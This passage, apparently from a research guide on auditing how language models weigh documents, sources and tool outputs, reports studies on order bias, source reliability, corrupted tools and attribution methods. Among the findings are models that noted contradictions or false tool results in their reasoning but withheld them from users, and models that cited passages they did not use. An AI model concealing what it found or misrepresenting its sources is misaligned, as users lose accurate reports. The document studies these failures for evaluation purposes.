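Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by each likelihood ratio, and the order of multiplication doesn't matter. If one article has a ratio of 3 and another a ratio of one third, a credence of 0.30 moves to 0.56 or 0.13 after the first article, depending on which is read first, and returns to 0.30 after the second. The final credence should also be the same in either order when the articles depend on each other, provided that the order carries no information.

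*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, October 2026) tested this on real biological results. A typical hypothesis was that a drug reduces the activity of a certain gene in a certain line of cancer cells. The models gave each hypothesis a probability after seeing up to 16 results from related experiments. The study measures the weight of evidence in decibans, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so a ratio of 3 is about 4.8 decibans.

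The experimenters had trained several versions of an open model, Qwen3-30B, to give better probabilities. The most accurate version was also the most biased towards evidence that came first. Its bias was 1.01 decibans, which multiplies the odds by 1.26 and would move a credence from 0.50 to 0.56. A model can therefore forecast well on average and still give answers that depend on the order of the evidence. Letting a model reason before it answered reduced the bias by about 0.5 decibans, both before and after training.

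Igoe and colleagues also compared the combined weight of a supporting and an opposing result shown together with the sum of their separate weights. For the most accurate version, the two differed by 4.16 decibans, a factor of 2.6 in the odds. This difference is weaker evidence of a fault than the order test provides, because results from related experiments may not be independent given the hypothesis, and separate weights should add up only if they are.

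A report's position in the prompt is easy to confuse with the date of the event it describes. A notice that a journal has withdrawn the drug trial should change the model's credence wherever the notice appears in the prompt. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) varied position and event time separately in invented disputes about matters such as schedules and locations. Event time changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by 99.8 percentage points, and position changed them by 0.2. For Qwen3.5-27B, the figures were 52 and 44. An auditor should shuffle the articles but keep each article's date unchanged, and should remove phrases such as "as the previous article reported", which change meaning when the articles move.

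Presenting the articles in their original order and then in reverse is a quick first test. As with other shifts, the auditor should report both the signed and the absolute difference. The result may apply only to the prompt format tested. In the same experiments, adding irrelevant text to the prompt cut the effect of position on Qwen3.5-27B from 42 points to 16.

Averaging over several orders gives a more stable credence, but a user who sees only one order can still get an answer that depends on it. In *Elicitation Matters* (2026), a language model could end with different answers when the same data came in a different order, whereas a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model, always ended in the same state. Training may help, but in the one reported attempt, a training term that penalised order effects reduced a measure of them only slightly, from 0.043 to 0.036 (*Provenance-Aware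 Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, 2026).

### Recognising a reliable source and acting on it

Models often identify the better source but fail to use that information when choosing whom to believe. Zhang and colleagues described two people who disagreed, one whose earlier reports had been right 7 times out of 8 and one whose reports had been right 4 times out of 8. At face value, the better record gives a new report a likelihood ratio of 7, while the worse one is no better than a coin toss. They asked models which person had the better record and, separately, whose version to believe. Then they swapped the two records. The table shows how often models identified the better record and how much the swap changed their choices.

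| Model | Identified the better record (%) | Change in choice (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8 | 33.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0 | 73.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0 | 88.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | 100.0 |

With everything else equal, a model should follow the source with the better record every time, as GPT-6 Sol did. Reminding some models of the facts made a difference. When the experimenters restated the records just before the question, the change in Qwen3.5-27B's choices rose from 1 point to 26, and an explicit rule for weighing evidence raised it to 64. A smaller Qwen model hardly responded to either. Asking a model which source it trusts is therefore no substitute for swapping the sources and watching its answers.

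The same gap appears with realistic documents. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) uses articles about fictional agencies, crimes and disasters, written in the style of sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction and unsigned conspiracy tracts. In one task, the only relevant document was untrustworthy, and the prompt told the model to ignore such sources and say "I don't know". Every model repeated the document's answer more than 35% of the time, and most did so nearly always.

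The models did much better when a reliable document contradicted the unreliable one, which suggests that they could tell the two apart. Reasoning models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also did better than the others, but larger models within a family did not reliably beat smaller ones. The models were told to ignore untrustworthy sources, so it is less likely that they were only reporting what a document said. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the error rates may not hold for current ones.

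In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, questions with numerical answers, such as a country's ratio of pupils to teachers in 1984. They then told the model that a news site gave a different figure, and asked again. The site was one of 132 real ones with published reliability ratings. The size of the change in the answer correlated only 0.03 with the site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. These correlations mix questions with very different scales, which could hide a real effect. But in comparisons matched on the question and the size of the error, the models changed their answers more for the more reliable site in 51 to 52% of cases, close to the 50% expected by chance.

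Ashkinaze and colleagues tested whether models judge sources badly or fail to use good judgement. When asked to rate each site before answering, the models were moderately good judges, and their ratings correlated with the published ones at 0.41. In these trials, how far they changed their answers correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings and at 0.09 with the published ones. Asking for a rating first therefore helped the models act on their judgement of a site, but errors in the ratings limited the benefit. Instructing the models to combine the old and new information in a Bayesian way also made them more responsive to reliability, but they abandoned more correct answers. Newer and larger models were better at resisting false figures but no better at distinguishing sources.

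### When a label should matter

A source label can justifiably change a model's belief, because who published a report is part of the evidence. Suppose a manufacturer announces success for 90% of drugs that work and 60% of those that don't, while a regulator endorses 30% of drugs that work and 2% of those that don't. The manufacturer's announcement has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and the regulator's endorsement has a ratio of 15. If the prior probability that a drug works is 0.30, the announcement justifies a credence of 0.39 and the endorsement justifies 0.87, even if both statements use the same words.

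A label should therefore change a credence when it changes how likely the report would be if the claim were false. It should matter less when the article already contains the information the label stands for. If a manufacturer's report includes the full trial data and an independent group has checked the analysis, there is much less reason to discount it. The label may also be false, since anyone can put "Reuters" above a text. A model whose credence changes less than the named source would justify may be allowing for forgery.

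No single ranking of sources can serve as the standard, because a source's credibility depends on the claim. A patient, for example, is a better source than a ministry on how a tablet made them feel. In experiments by Schuster and colleagues, models mostly preferred governments to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals, but the researchers decline to call that order correct. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) also treats credibility as depending on the claim, and tests whether a source's record in one field affects a model's trust in it in another. An auditor who uses general reliability ratings should apply them only to the kind of claim the raters assessed.

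Some labels should have no effect once the prompt states how reliable the source is. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) gave each source a reliability of 0.8 and varied only the source's described race. In one configuration, the model disregarded the report 46% of the time when the source was Black and 9% when the source was white. When it used the report, it treated Black sources as slightly more reliable, at 0.85 compared with 0.81. Averaging only the answers that used the report would have hidden how much more often the model disregarded Black sources, so the auditor should count refusals and unchanged credences separately.

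Label tests are most informative when the auditor knows in advance whether, and in which direction, the answer should change. The auditor can swap two sources' track records, which should change the answer, and then swap two names or usernames with equal records, which should not. The sentence that introduces the report must stay the same throughout, because Jhang found that "someone said" was enough to make most models update less. If the auditor can also state each source's accuracy, as in the experiments with fictitious advisers, Bayes' rule gives both the direction and the size of the correct change.

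## What happens when models are given documents, search and tools

Many experiments measure how a model's answers change after it receives documents, a search engine or another tool. Some also have a standard for how the answers should have changed. Without one, we can't tell which changes were justified.

### Political books

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked a model some questions, gave it a task that filled its prompt with new text, and then asked the same questions again. One part of the study used 51 survey questions that had the model support or oppose statements on political topics such as gun control and a ban on single-use plastics. In the reading task, the model received up to 80,000 words by or about a political or historical figure. In the research task, it searched the web for material on the same 14 topics,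 half of which leaned conservative and half progressive.

The experimenters also gave each model practical tasks in which its choice of tool implied a political position, and another model classified each choice by the side it supported. The table shows the percentage of answers that changed.

| Model | Stated view, reading | Stated view, research | Tool choice, reading | Tool choice, research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
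| Grok 4 | 27.2 | 10.8 | 23.3 | 24.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.4 | 10.6 | 17.8 | 14.9 |
| GPT-5 | 13.5 | 1.7 | 10.1 | 9.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0 | 9.5 | 25.6 | 23.6 |

Stated views changed less after research than after reading, perhaps because the research agent collected short excerpts and summaries instead of whole books. Tool choices changed by about the same amount after both tasks. An auditor who asked GPT-5 only for its views after research would have seen almost no change, although nearly 10% of its tool choices had changed.

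Some of these changes may be noise, because the main comparison didn't include repeating the questions with nothing added. Given GPT-5's 1.7%, its stated views seem to have varied little by chance, so most of the 13.5% change after reading is probably a real effect. There is no similar figure for estimating the noise in its tool choices. GPT-5's answers also didn't always move toward the views in the text. It gave conservative answers to 21.6% of the questions at first, and that share rose by 7.2 points after conservative texts and fell by 1.4 points after progressive ones. The average shift toward the text was therefore only 4.3 points, so for 13.5% of answers to have changed, about a third of the changes must have gone the other way.

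The study counts any change after new text as a belief shift, without a standard for judging whether the change was justified, and its survey questions have no known right answers. A good book on gun control might give a reader sound reasons to change their mind, so the 27.2% figure for Grok 4 could reflect gullibility or open-mindedness. The same problem affects the study's persuasion experiments, which used moral dilemmas and safety questions. Of the techniques tested, presenting relevant facts changed GPT-5's stated views most often, in 72.7% of cases, and it is also the technique most likely to justify a change.

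Another experiment by Geng and colleagues came closer to testing whether the changes were justified. For each of ten survey topics, they blanked out the sentences in a text that were closest in meaning to the topic. With three conservative texts, Grok 4's answers changed in 90% of cases when it read the full text, and in 90% when the 200 closest sentences were missing. They concluded that the books' general framing caused the shifts, which would make them hard to justify. However, three texts and ten topics give only 30 cases, and the 200 sentences alone also changed 90% of the answers. An argument can also remain in a long book after the sentences that name the topic are removed. Using an equally long book on an unrelated subject as a placebo would test the effect of framing more directly.

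### Scientific results and contradictory passages

A change in belief is easier to judge when the documents concern settled facts. In the biological experiments by Igoe and colleagues, the outcomes were known, and the same 16 results moved some models about three times as far as others. Qwen3 without reasoning moved 4.37 decibans towards the truth on average, and Claude Opus 5 moved 1.39. From a credence of 0.50, those shifts would give 0.73 and 0.58. At least one model seems to have misjudged the evidence, unless Claude was right to move less because its starting credence already reflected some of what the results showed.

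Other experiments give a model a passage that contradicts its answer from memory. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026), models adopted the passage's answer in most cases on every dataset but one. GPT and Claude kept their own answers most often, while Gemini behaved more like the open-weight models. Gemini and two open-weight models often noted the contradiction in their reasoning but left it out of their explanation to the user. Claude mentioned contradictions more often in its explanation than in its reasoning. An auditor who reads only the final answers would therefore miss many contradictions that the models noted in their reasoning.

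*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) includes only questions the model had answered correctly without documents, so any later errors come from the added text and not from gaps in the model's knowledge. This selection shows what caused a change, but not that the change was unreasonable, because someone who reads several documents that all contradict their memory may be right to doubt it.

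Unjustified changes in confidence are easier to identify when the added passages are irrelevant, but experiments with such passages have found both increases and decreases. In *NOVA* (2026), models became more confident on average when extra passages accompanied the one that contained the answer. In *URAG* (2026), adding ten random documents to ten retrieved ones made most systems less accurate and less certain on two of three tasks. The increase in the first experiment is hard to justify, but the decrease in the second may be reasonable because the systems were making more mistakes.

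Removing a document can be as informative a test as adding one. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) withdraws a piece of supporting evidence and examines whether the model's previous answer is still justified. The remaining evidence is sufficient in some cases but not in others, so a model can't pass by always changing its answer or always keeping it.

### Confidence in wrong answers after search and code

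In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared web search with a code interpreter, a tool that runs programs the model writes. They tested a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model in three settings: without a tool, with a tool and instructions for using it, and with a tool after further training in its use. They then averaged the model's stated confidence on the questions it got wrong in all three settings.

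| Questions and tool | Measure | No tool | Tool, same model | Tool, retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, search | Confidence when wrong | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| | Accuracy on all questions | 15.5% | 34.3% | 43.1% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics), code | Confidence when wrong | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| | Accuracy on all questions | 12.2% | 4.4% | 18.2% |

Xuan and colleagues conclude that search makes models overconfident and that running code reduces overconfidence. They suggest that a program often fails with an error message, showing that something is wrong, whereas a search nearly always returns something. The model may then become more confident because it has searched, even if it hasn't found good evidence. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it separately.

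The model in the last column was also retrained, so the largest differences in the table combine the effects of retraining and of adding a tool. Adding search without retraining raised confidence by only 0.022, out of a total rise of 0.069. With code, a little over half of the fall in confidence came before retraining, but accuracy also fell from 12.2% to 4.4% at that stage, so some drop in confidence was justified.

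Even the rise in confidence that came from search alone doesn't prove that the model updated badly. If the model couldn't tell which of its answers were right, its confidence in every answer should equal its accuracy, which was 0.155 without search and 0.343 with it. Its confidence in wrong answers would then more than double, yet it would be perfectly calibrated both times. The model's clearest fault is that its actual confidence in wrong answers was already 0.879 before it could search. A better test of the change would compare confidence with accuracy on all the questions, before and after the model gets the tool.

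Xuan and colleagues also developed a way to train models to give better confidence levels. The model states a confidence q between 0 and 1 with each answer and receives a reward:

reward for a right answer = 1 + b₁ × [1 − (1 − q)²]

reward for a wrong answer = −b₂ × q²

Here b₁ and b₂ are positive constants. Under this rule, a right answer always scores at least 1 and a wrong answer at most 0. An earlier rule gave zero for any answer with zero confidence, so a model could avoid penalties for wrong answers by reporting no confidence in them. When Xuan and colleagues trained the small Qwen model with the earlier rule, its calibration error on Natural Questions was 0.091, compared with 0.528 after ordinary search training, but its accuracy was only 22.3%. With the new rule, its calibration error was 0.303 and its accuracy was 45.5%.

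Training lowered the model's reported confidence and also made that confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The chance that the model gave a randomly chosen right answer more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one rose from 0.60 to 0.70. Its calibration error on a set of questions from outside its training data fell from 0.610 to 0.192. These results concern the model's final confidence and don't show whether that confidence responds correctly to what a search finds.

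### When search corrects the model

In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025), search changed many answers, and most of the changes were right. Models had to predict whether scientists had assigned low, medium, high or very high confidence to each of 300 statements from Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports. Search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 48.7% to 89.3%.

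At least 122 of the 300 answers therefore went from wrong to right. At most 32 went from right to wrong, since only 32 were wrong at the end. More than 40% of Gemini's answers changed, compared with 27.2% of Grok 4's after the political books, but here the known labels show that most of the changes were warranted.

The task was unusually well suited to search because the IPCC's reports are public and print the confidence label in brackets after each statement. Gemini may therefore have found the exact answer. Using it would be reasonable, but the result is weak evidence of how Gemini would weigh a news article about one drug trial. In the same study, Gemini 2.5 Flash's estimates also changed with no new evidence to justify the change. When the model reasoned for longer without search, it overestimated the scientists' confidence by 21.3% instead of 6%.

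Later studies found that search improves some answers and worsens others. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), four models estimated quantities in areas such as health and pay, and search improved only 39.8% of the estimates. It raised Claude Sonnet's median error by 140% and Gemini Pro's by 77%. GPT-5.2's median error fell from 5.5 to 2.6, but the drop was not statistically significant. *TimeSeek* (2026) found that search consistently improved forecasts about the economy and sport, but often made no difference to forecasts about politics and about science and technology, or made them worse.

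Search may help most where a model's initial confidence is least informative. In *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most*, She, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model documents retrieved from a medical collection. Its accuracy rose from 14.8% to 26.0% on specialist questions but fell from 80.8% to 79.4% on a broader set of health and biology questions. On the specialist questions, the model's confidence before retrieval barely distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones, scoring 0.506 where guessing gives 0.5. Five newer and larger models did little better, with scores from 0.408 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 0.614 for Qwen3.7-Plus. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model's most confident answers are the ones it should keep after reading a document.

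Comparisons with and without search can also differ in other parts of the procedure. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) tested five commercial models that answered in one step without search. With search, three needed a second step to convert their text into a final choice. For two of these, the second step used only the text from the first step, not the original question, so the conversion may have caused some of the changed answers.

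### How models combine a tool's answer with their own

Some tools supply an answer instead of evidence. For example, a faulty calculator might return 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) studied how models combine a tool's answer with the one they would have given without it. The study ran more than ten million trials on twelve open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Ministral families, in subjects ranging from arithmetic to genetics.

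For each problem, they measured how probable the model considered each possible answer. They then showed it a proposed answer, either as a tool's output or in a message from a user, and measured the probabilities again. They describe the change with an update law. For a proposed answer v and another answer y:

final log odds of v against y = w × original log odds of v against y + effect of the report

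The prior weight w plays the same role as a in the earlier regression on log odds, so it should be 1. In the arithmetic experiments, w was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models tested, so every model gave its own view too little weight. Models gave their own view less weight when a number came from a tool (0.00 to 0.44) than when it came from a user message (0.30 to 0.85). The small Gemma 4 E4B had a w of 0.00 for tool outputs, which means it disregarded its original view completely.

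Suppose a model gives 127 a probability of 0.90 and 137 a probability of 0.10, and a calculator reports 137. Suppose also that the calculator is right 90% of the time and that its errors are spread evenly over nine wrong values. It is then 0.90 ÷ (0.10 ÷ 9) = 81 times as likely to report 137 if the correct answer is 137 as it is if the correct answer is 127. The model's odds for 137 should therefore rise from 1:9 to 9:1, a probability of 0.90. With a prior weight of 0.4, the probability would rise to 0.97 instead.

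In this example, the model should favour the wrong answer, because a calculator that is usually right is strong evidence. So the share of false reports that a model accepts can't alone show that the model is too trusting. The prior weight is more useful because it should be 1 whether the tool is right 60% or 99% of the time.

A model's estimated prior weight could still be below 1 even if its belief changes are justified. Kawada and Kellis estimate the weight by comparing reports of answers the model finds more and less plausible. If a model expects the tool to make the same mistakes it makes, it should give less weight to reports of plausible wrong answers, which would also lower the estimate. The method also needs the probabilities of the possible answers, which many companies don't reveal, so the study gives no figures for closed models such as GPT and Claude.

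Under the law, an agent that uses several tools discounts its earlier view again with each new report, so a prior weight of 0.4 falls to 0.16 after two reports. When Kawada and Kellis tested pairs of messages, the models gave the later message more weight. But seven of the nine discounted their earlier view less than the law predicts, and most gave little extra weight to an identical repeat.

Some tools report a rate, such as the share of patients who benefit from a drug. Li and colleagues point out that Bayes' rule doesn't determine how to update on such a report without assumptions about the source. A reader who thinks the source is probably right should keep the reported rate while new cases are compatible with it and abandon it once they are not.

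### Mistakes the model already finds plausible

Models are more likely to accept a false report when it matches a mistake they tend to make. Kawada and Kellis compared how often each model accepted its own most common wrong answer to a problem with how often it accepted wrong answers it had never given, matched for the size of the error. Gemma 4 31B accepted its usual mistake 65% of the time and the other wrong answers 6% of the time. Two Llama models with 70 billion parameters accepted their usual mistakes 99% of the time and the others 63 to 66% of the time. Experiments that replace a tool's output with an arbitrary wrong number can therefore underestimate the risk that a model will accept a false report.

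Bayes' rule requires part of this difference. If two wrong answers receive equally strong support, the one that was more probable before should still be more probable afterwards. But a model goes wrong if it ignores the possibility that the tool makes the same mistakes it does, which is a real concern when the tool is another language model. In the calculator example, if half of the tool's errors on this problem are 137, a report of 137 has a likelihood ratio of only 18, and the model should give 137 a probability of 0.67, not 0.90.

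The same kind of false report can also help or harm a model, depending on how well the model does alone. Showing models a wrong answer close to the right one raised their accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6% on problems they almost never solved, but cut it from 76.3% to 22.4% on problems they usually solved. An auditor therefore needs to know how well the model does alone before judging how much it should rely on a tool.

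### Adopting an answer the model has rejected

Kawada and Kellis also gave the models logic puzzles in which every condition in a list, such as "A is true or B is false or C is true", must hold. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one takes only a pass through the list. Each proposed solution they showed the models broke at least one condition. In a separate call, they asked each model to judge the same solutions and let it write out its working.

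Eleven of the twelve models rejected at least 90% of the false solutions when asked to judge them. When given the same false solutions as proposed answers to the puzzle, the models adopted 93 to 100% of those they had rejected. Qwen3-32B rejected every false solution and then adopted them all. In physics and molecular biology, the models adopted 42 to 99% of the wrong answers they had rejected, depending on the model and the task.

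These changes are easier to criticise than the ones after the political books because each model was able to find the fault, though it may not have done so when it answered. Without room to write out their working, ten of the twelve models were no better than chance at judging whole solutions. In the scientific tasks, most models used very little of the working space they had. Gemma 4 31B was the exception. It adopted 93% of the wrong proposals when asked for an immediate answer. With room to work, it adopted 45% in the third of cases where it worked least and 21% in the third where it worked most. Some of the failures may therefore come from not checking rather than from ignoring the result of a check.

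A model can represent a warning sign in its activations without using it. In the calculator example, a false report of 138 has the wrong last digit, while 137 has the right one. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe distinguished wrong answers with the right last digit from those without it 84% of the time, but Llama's answers hardly changed when Kawada and Kellis shifted the activations along the probe's direction. In Gemma 4 E4B, the probe was less accurate, at 75%, yet shifting the activations raised acceptance of the proposed answers from 37% to 53%. By Herrmann and Levinstein's use criterion, only Gemma's representation would count as belief-like.

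Asking a model afterwards whether the tool was right doesn't settle the matter either. Before answering 60 problems, Llama judged the proposed answer correct in 58. The experimenters then changed its internal state so that it adopted none of the proposed answers, and it judged all 60 incorrect. Its judgments changed with its final answers, even though the problems and reports stayed the same.

### Conflicts between tools and memory

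Even when no one has corrupted a tool's output, it can disagree with the model's memory. In *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025) asked models each question twice, telling them to use only their memory the first time and only tools the second. They counted any difference between the two answers as a conflict. Because they knew the right answers, they could also see which answer was better. The table gives percentages of all questions.

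| Model | Conflicts | Only tool right | Only memory right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.1 | 7.2 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 9.1 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 26.9 | 8.3 | 11.6 | 7.0 |
| QwQ 32B | 75.4 | 5.6 | 33.4 | 36.4 |

The tool's answer was usually better than memory for GPT-4o and Llama, but memory was better for the two Qwen models. A tool's answer also depends on how the model uses the tool, so a wrong answer may come from a badly written query. There is no general rule that a model should trust tools over memory, but an auditor can work out which policy would have been better for a particular model.

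Cheng and colleagues then asked each model to resolve the conflicts between its memory and the tool. GPT-4o chose the wrong answer 41.9% of the time when the tool was correct and 41.7% of the time when its memory was correct. At those rates, it would have resolved conflicts correctly on about 5.8% of all questions, compared with 7.2% if it had always trusted the tool. This is better evidence of a fault than the number of conflicts, because it shows that GPT-4o would have done better by following a simple rule.

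Cheng and colleagues also tried to reduce the conflicts. Warning the models about misinformation made little difference, lowering GPT-4o's conflict rate from 14.1% to 13.8%, while retrieving extra documents lowered it to 11.5%. But fewer conflicts aren't always an improvement, because a model has no conflict when its memory and tools give the same wrong answer. The study used models that are now old, and it measured answers instead of credences.

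More recent experiments with deliberately corrupted tools suggest that the problem has continued. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (September 2026) tested 14 models with web search, a code interpreter and a second language model acting as an assistant. On average, the models adopted corrupted results from each tool more than a third of the time, and from web search 68.0% of the time. They often replaced answers they had got right without tools. Some questioned a corrupted result in their reasoning, or stated the correct answer there, and then gave the user the false result without a warning.

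Instructions to verify results reduced this for all three tools and largely preserved accuracy when the tools worked properly. Accuracy with working tools needs to be measured too, because a model that rejected every tool result would never adopt a false one. *When Tools Lie* (October 2026) also checks for excessive distrust. It corrupts at most one tool result in each mathematics problem and separately counts how often a model wrongly flags a valid result while verifying. Accuracy fell most when the model did no verification, and requiring it to reflect on its work substantially reduced the loss.

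## Interpreting the tests together in a worked audit

Most test results have more than one possible cause, so an auditor has to combine several tests before blaming the model, the tool or the measurement. The audit below shows how, using invented numbers.

### The audit

A developer wants to give the drug model a news search tool. The auditor writes 120 claims: 90 about the drug, including the logically related claims, and 30 controls. An encouraging report supports half of the drug claims and counts against the other half. To keep the arithmetic simple, its likelihood ratio is always 3 for each claim in the first half and one third for each claim in the second. The smallest shift that matters is again 0.2 in log odds.

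The table gives average shifts in log odds for the drug claims, where positive values are shifts towards the position the encouraging report supports. Each average has a standard error of 0.07, which accounts for correlated shifts among related claims. The irrelevant articles come from a search on another subject, so the lack of news about the drug in them is not evidence against the drug.

| What the model receives | Average shift | 95% interval | Justified shift | A claim at 0.30 moves to |
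|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool, unused | 0.03 | −0.11 to 0.17 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Irrelevant results | 0.25 | 0.11 to 0.39 | 0 | 0.35 |
| One relevant report | 1.10 | 0.96 to 1.24 | 1.10 | 0.56 |
| Three reprints of that report | 2.40 | 2.26 to 2.54 | 1.10 | 0.83 |

Offering the tool has no detectable effect. The 90% interval runs from −0.09 to 0.15, inside the limit of 0.2, so any effect is too small to matter.

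Irrelevant text shifts the model's credences by more than three standard errors. A general increase in credence that claims are true can't explain this, because it would cancel out between the two halves of the claims. The shift is small, but it could still raise a credence from 0.22 to 0.27, above the doctor's prescribing threshold of 0.25.

One relevant report produces the justified shift, but two errors could be cancelling out. The model might shift by 0.25 after any text and by only 0.85 in response to the report's content, which is too little. To check, the auditor substitutes a report of a failed trial, with the likelihood ratios reversed. A model that weighs reports correctly should move by −1.10, while one with both errors should move by only −0.60. The model moves by −1.07, so the auditor concludes that it weighs a single report correctly.

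Three reprints of one report justify no more belief change than a single copy, but the model overcounts them by 1.30, treating the two extra copies as about 1.2 additional reports. A claim that starts at 0.30 rises to 0.83, but only a rise to 0.56 is justified.

The coherence tests miss this error because the credences in each claim and its negation still add up to about 1. When the auditor asks in advance how confident the model would be if three websites carried the same agency story, the model answers 0.56. It can therefore handle copies when someone points them out, and it probably makes the error because it doesn't recognise them in the search results.

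### From patterns to causes

Other audits will produce other patterns. This table lists common ones, with a test that would help to separate the possible causes.

| Pattern | Likely causes | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Credences move when the tool is available but unused | A longer prompt, or something the tool's description suggests | Offer an unrelated tool with an equally long description |
| Irrelevant articles move credences | The length, subject or tone of the text | Compare random text with neutral text on and off the topic, all of equal length |
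| One report moves credences too far | Too much weight on the report, or too little on the prior | Use claims with priors from 0.10 to 0.90 |
| Copies count as new evidence | Repetition, the number of outlets, or more text | Show three copies from one outlet, then one report with two unrelated articles |
| Errors appear only when the model chooses its own searches | One-sided queries, or stopping at a convenient moment | Replay the same articles in a fixed sequence |
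| The stated number moves but choices do not | The model reports what the article states, or the choices are too coarse | Ask separately what the article states and what is true, and add more choices |
| A claim moves but its negation does not | A failure to update related claims, or an effect of wording | Average each claim over several wordings |
| High credences fall and low ones rise | Noise, overconfident priors or overreaction | Take a second reading of the prior, and add claims with known answers |
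| Many credences change but the average shift is zero | Noise, or real changes in opposite directions | Compare the average absolute change with the noise floor |

The test with different priors can distinguish errors that produce the same posterior from a single prior. If a claim starts at 0.10 and a report has a likelihood ratio of 3, the correct posterior is 0.25. A model that gives its prior half the proper weight reaches 0.50, and so does a model that gives the report double weight. If the claim starts at 0.90 instead, the correct posterior is 0.96, but the first model stays at 0.90 and the second reaches 0.99. Kawada and Kellis use the same principle to estimate prior weight from how strongly the final log odds depend on the original log odds.

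For neutral text, *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) recommends random text of matching length. Neutral text about the same topic is a riskier baseline. In *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026), on-topic neutral passages about work raised models' preference for remote work by 7.9 percentage points, while off-topic ones raised it by 1.7. Both intervals included zero, so the difference may be chance, but an auditor who used the on-topic passages as a baseline would have measured a smaller effect for an article in favour of remote work than one who used the off-topic passages.

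The most useful comparison for copied reports is with independent ones. *LaunderBench* (2026) includes both cases with at least two primary records that do not cite each other and cases where two apparently separate citation chains lead back to the same source. A model that discounts both kinds equally is discounting agreement in general instead of tracing sources.

### Removing documents one at a time

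If a model's credence changes after it reads several documents, the auditor can look for the cause with leave-one-out attribution, which means deleting each document in turn and measuring the credence again. In another invented example, a search returns a trial report with a likelihood ratio of 3, a regulator's warning with a ratio of 0.5, and an article about football. Together they should raise a credence from 0.30 to 0.39.

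| Deleted document | New credence | Effect of the document (log odds) |
|---|---|---|
| Trial report | 0.18 | +1.10 |
| Regulator's warning | 0.56 | −0.69 |
| Football article | 0.39 | 0.00 |

The method recovers each document's contribution here because the documents don't overlap. It fails for three reprints of one story. If a model handles copies correctly, deleting any one reprint leaves its credence at 0.56, so each appears to have no effect, even though deleting all three returns the credence to 0.30.

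Such overlap is common in real documents. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) sampled questions from one benchmark of long documents and found that about a fifth relied on a fact that also appeared outside the marked location. For these questions, they hid the marked location and then every known copy. Across four models, 41 to 56% of the correct answers stayed correct after the first step but not the second, though each figure is based on only 25 to 32 questions. The auditor can avoid the problem by grouping copies and deleting the whole group, but Yuan and colleagues point out that this still doesn't show which copy the model used.

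An auditor can use Shapley values to divide credit among overlapping documents. A document's Shapley value is the average effect of adding it, taken over every order in which the documents could be added. If a model handles copies correctly, the first of three reprints adds 1.10 and the other two add nothing. Each reprint comes first in a third of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.37. In the audited model, each has a value of 0.80. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) notes that exact calculation is impractical at scale. Ten documents have 1,024 possible combinations, so 120 claims would require 122,880 readings.

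Deletion can also miss a document's influence when the model already knows what the document reports. *Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) compared leave-one-out deletion with a trained probe at finding the passages that people had marked as evidence. The two did about equally well when a single passage could change the answer, but leave-one-out did worse when evidence was duplicated or the model could answer without the text.

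The model's citations can't replace these tests, because a model may cite a passage it didn't use. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a value throughout the retrieved passages with a false one and asked the question again. If the model repeated the original value, it had answered from memory. This happened for 1.2 to 15.7% of the claims they could test, depending on the model, and the four larger models still attached a citation to at least 89% of those answers. Leave-one-out only weakly identified which answers came from memory, scoring 0.54 to 0.67, where guessing would score 0.5.

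An auditor can make the same substitution by changing the trial's result from success to failure, then check whether the credence reverses. However, the change may be too obvious. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model objected to the altered source and gave the true value in about a quarter of cases.

### When one search leads to the next

Deletion has two meanings when an agent chooses its own searches. Suppose the first article only names a trial, and the agent then searches for that name and finds the trial report. If the auditor deletes the first article but keeps the report, the credence stays at 0.56. If the auditor deletes the article and lets the agent continue from there, the agent may never find the report, in which case the credence stays at 0.30 and the article has a total effect of 1.10 despite having no direct effect.

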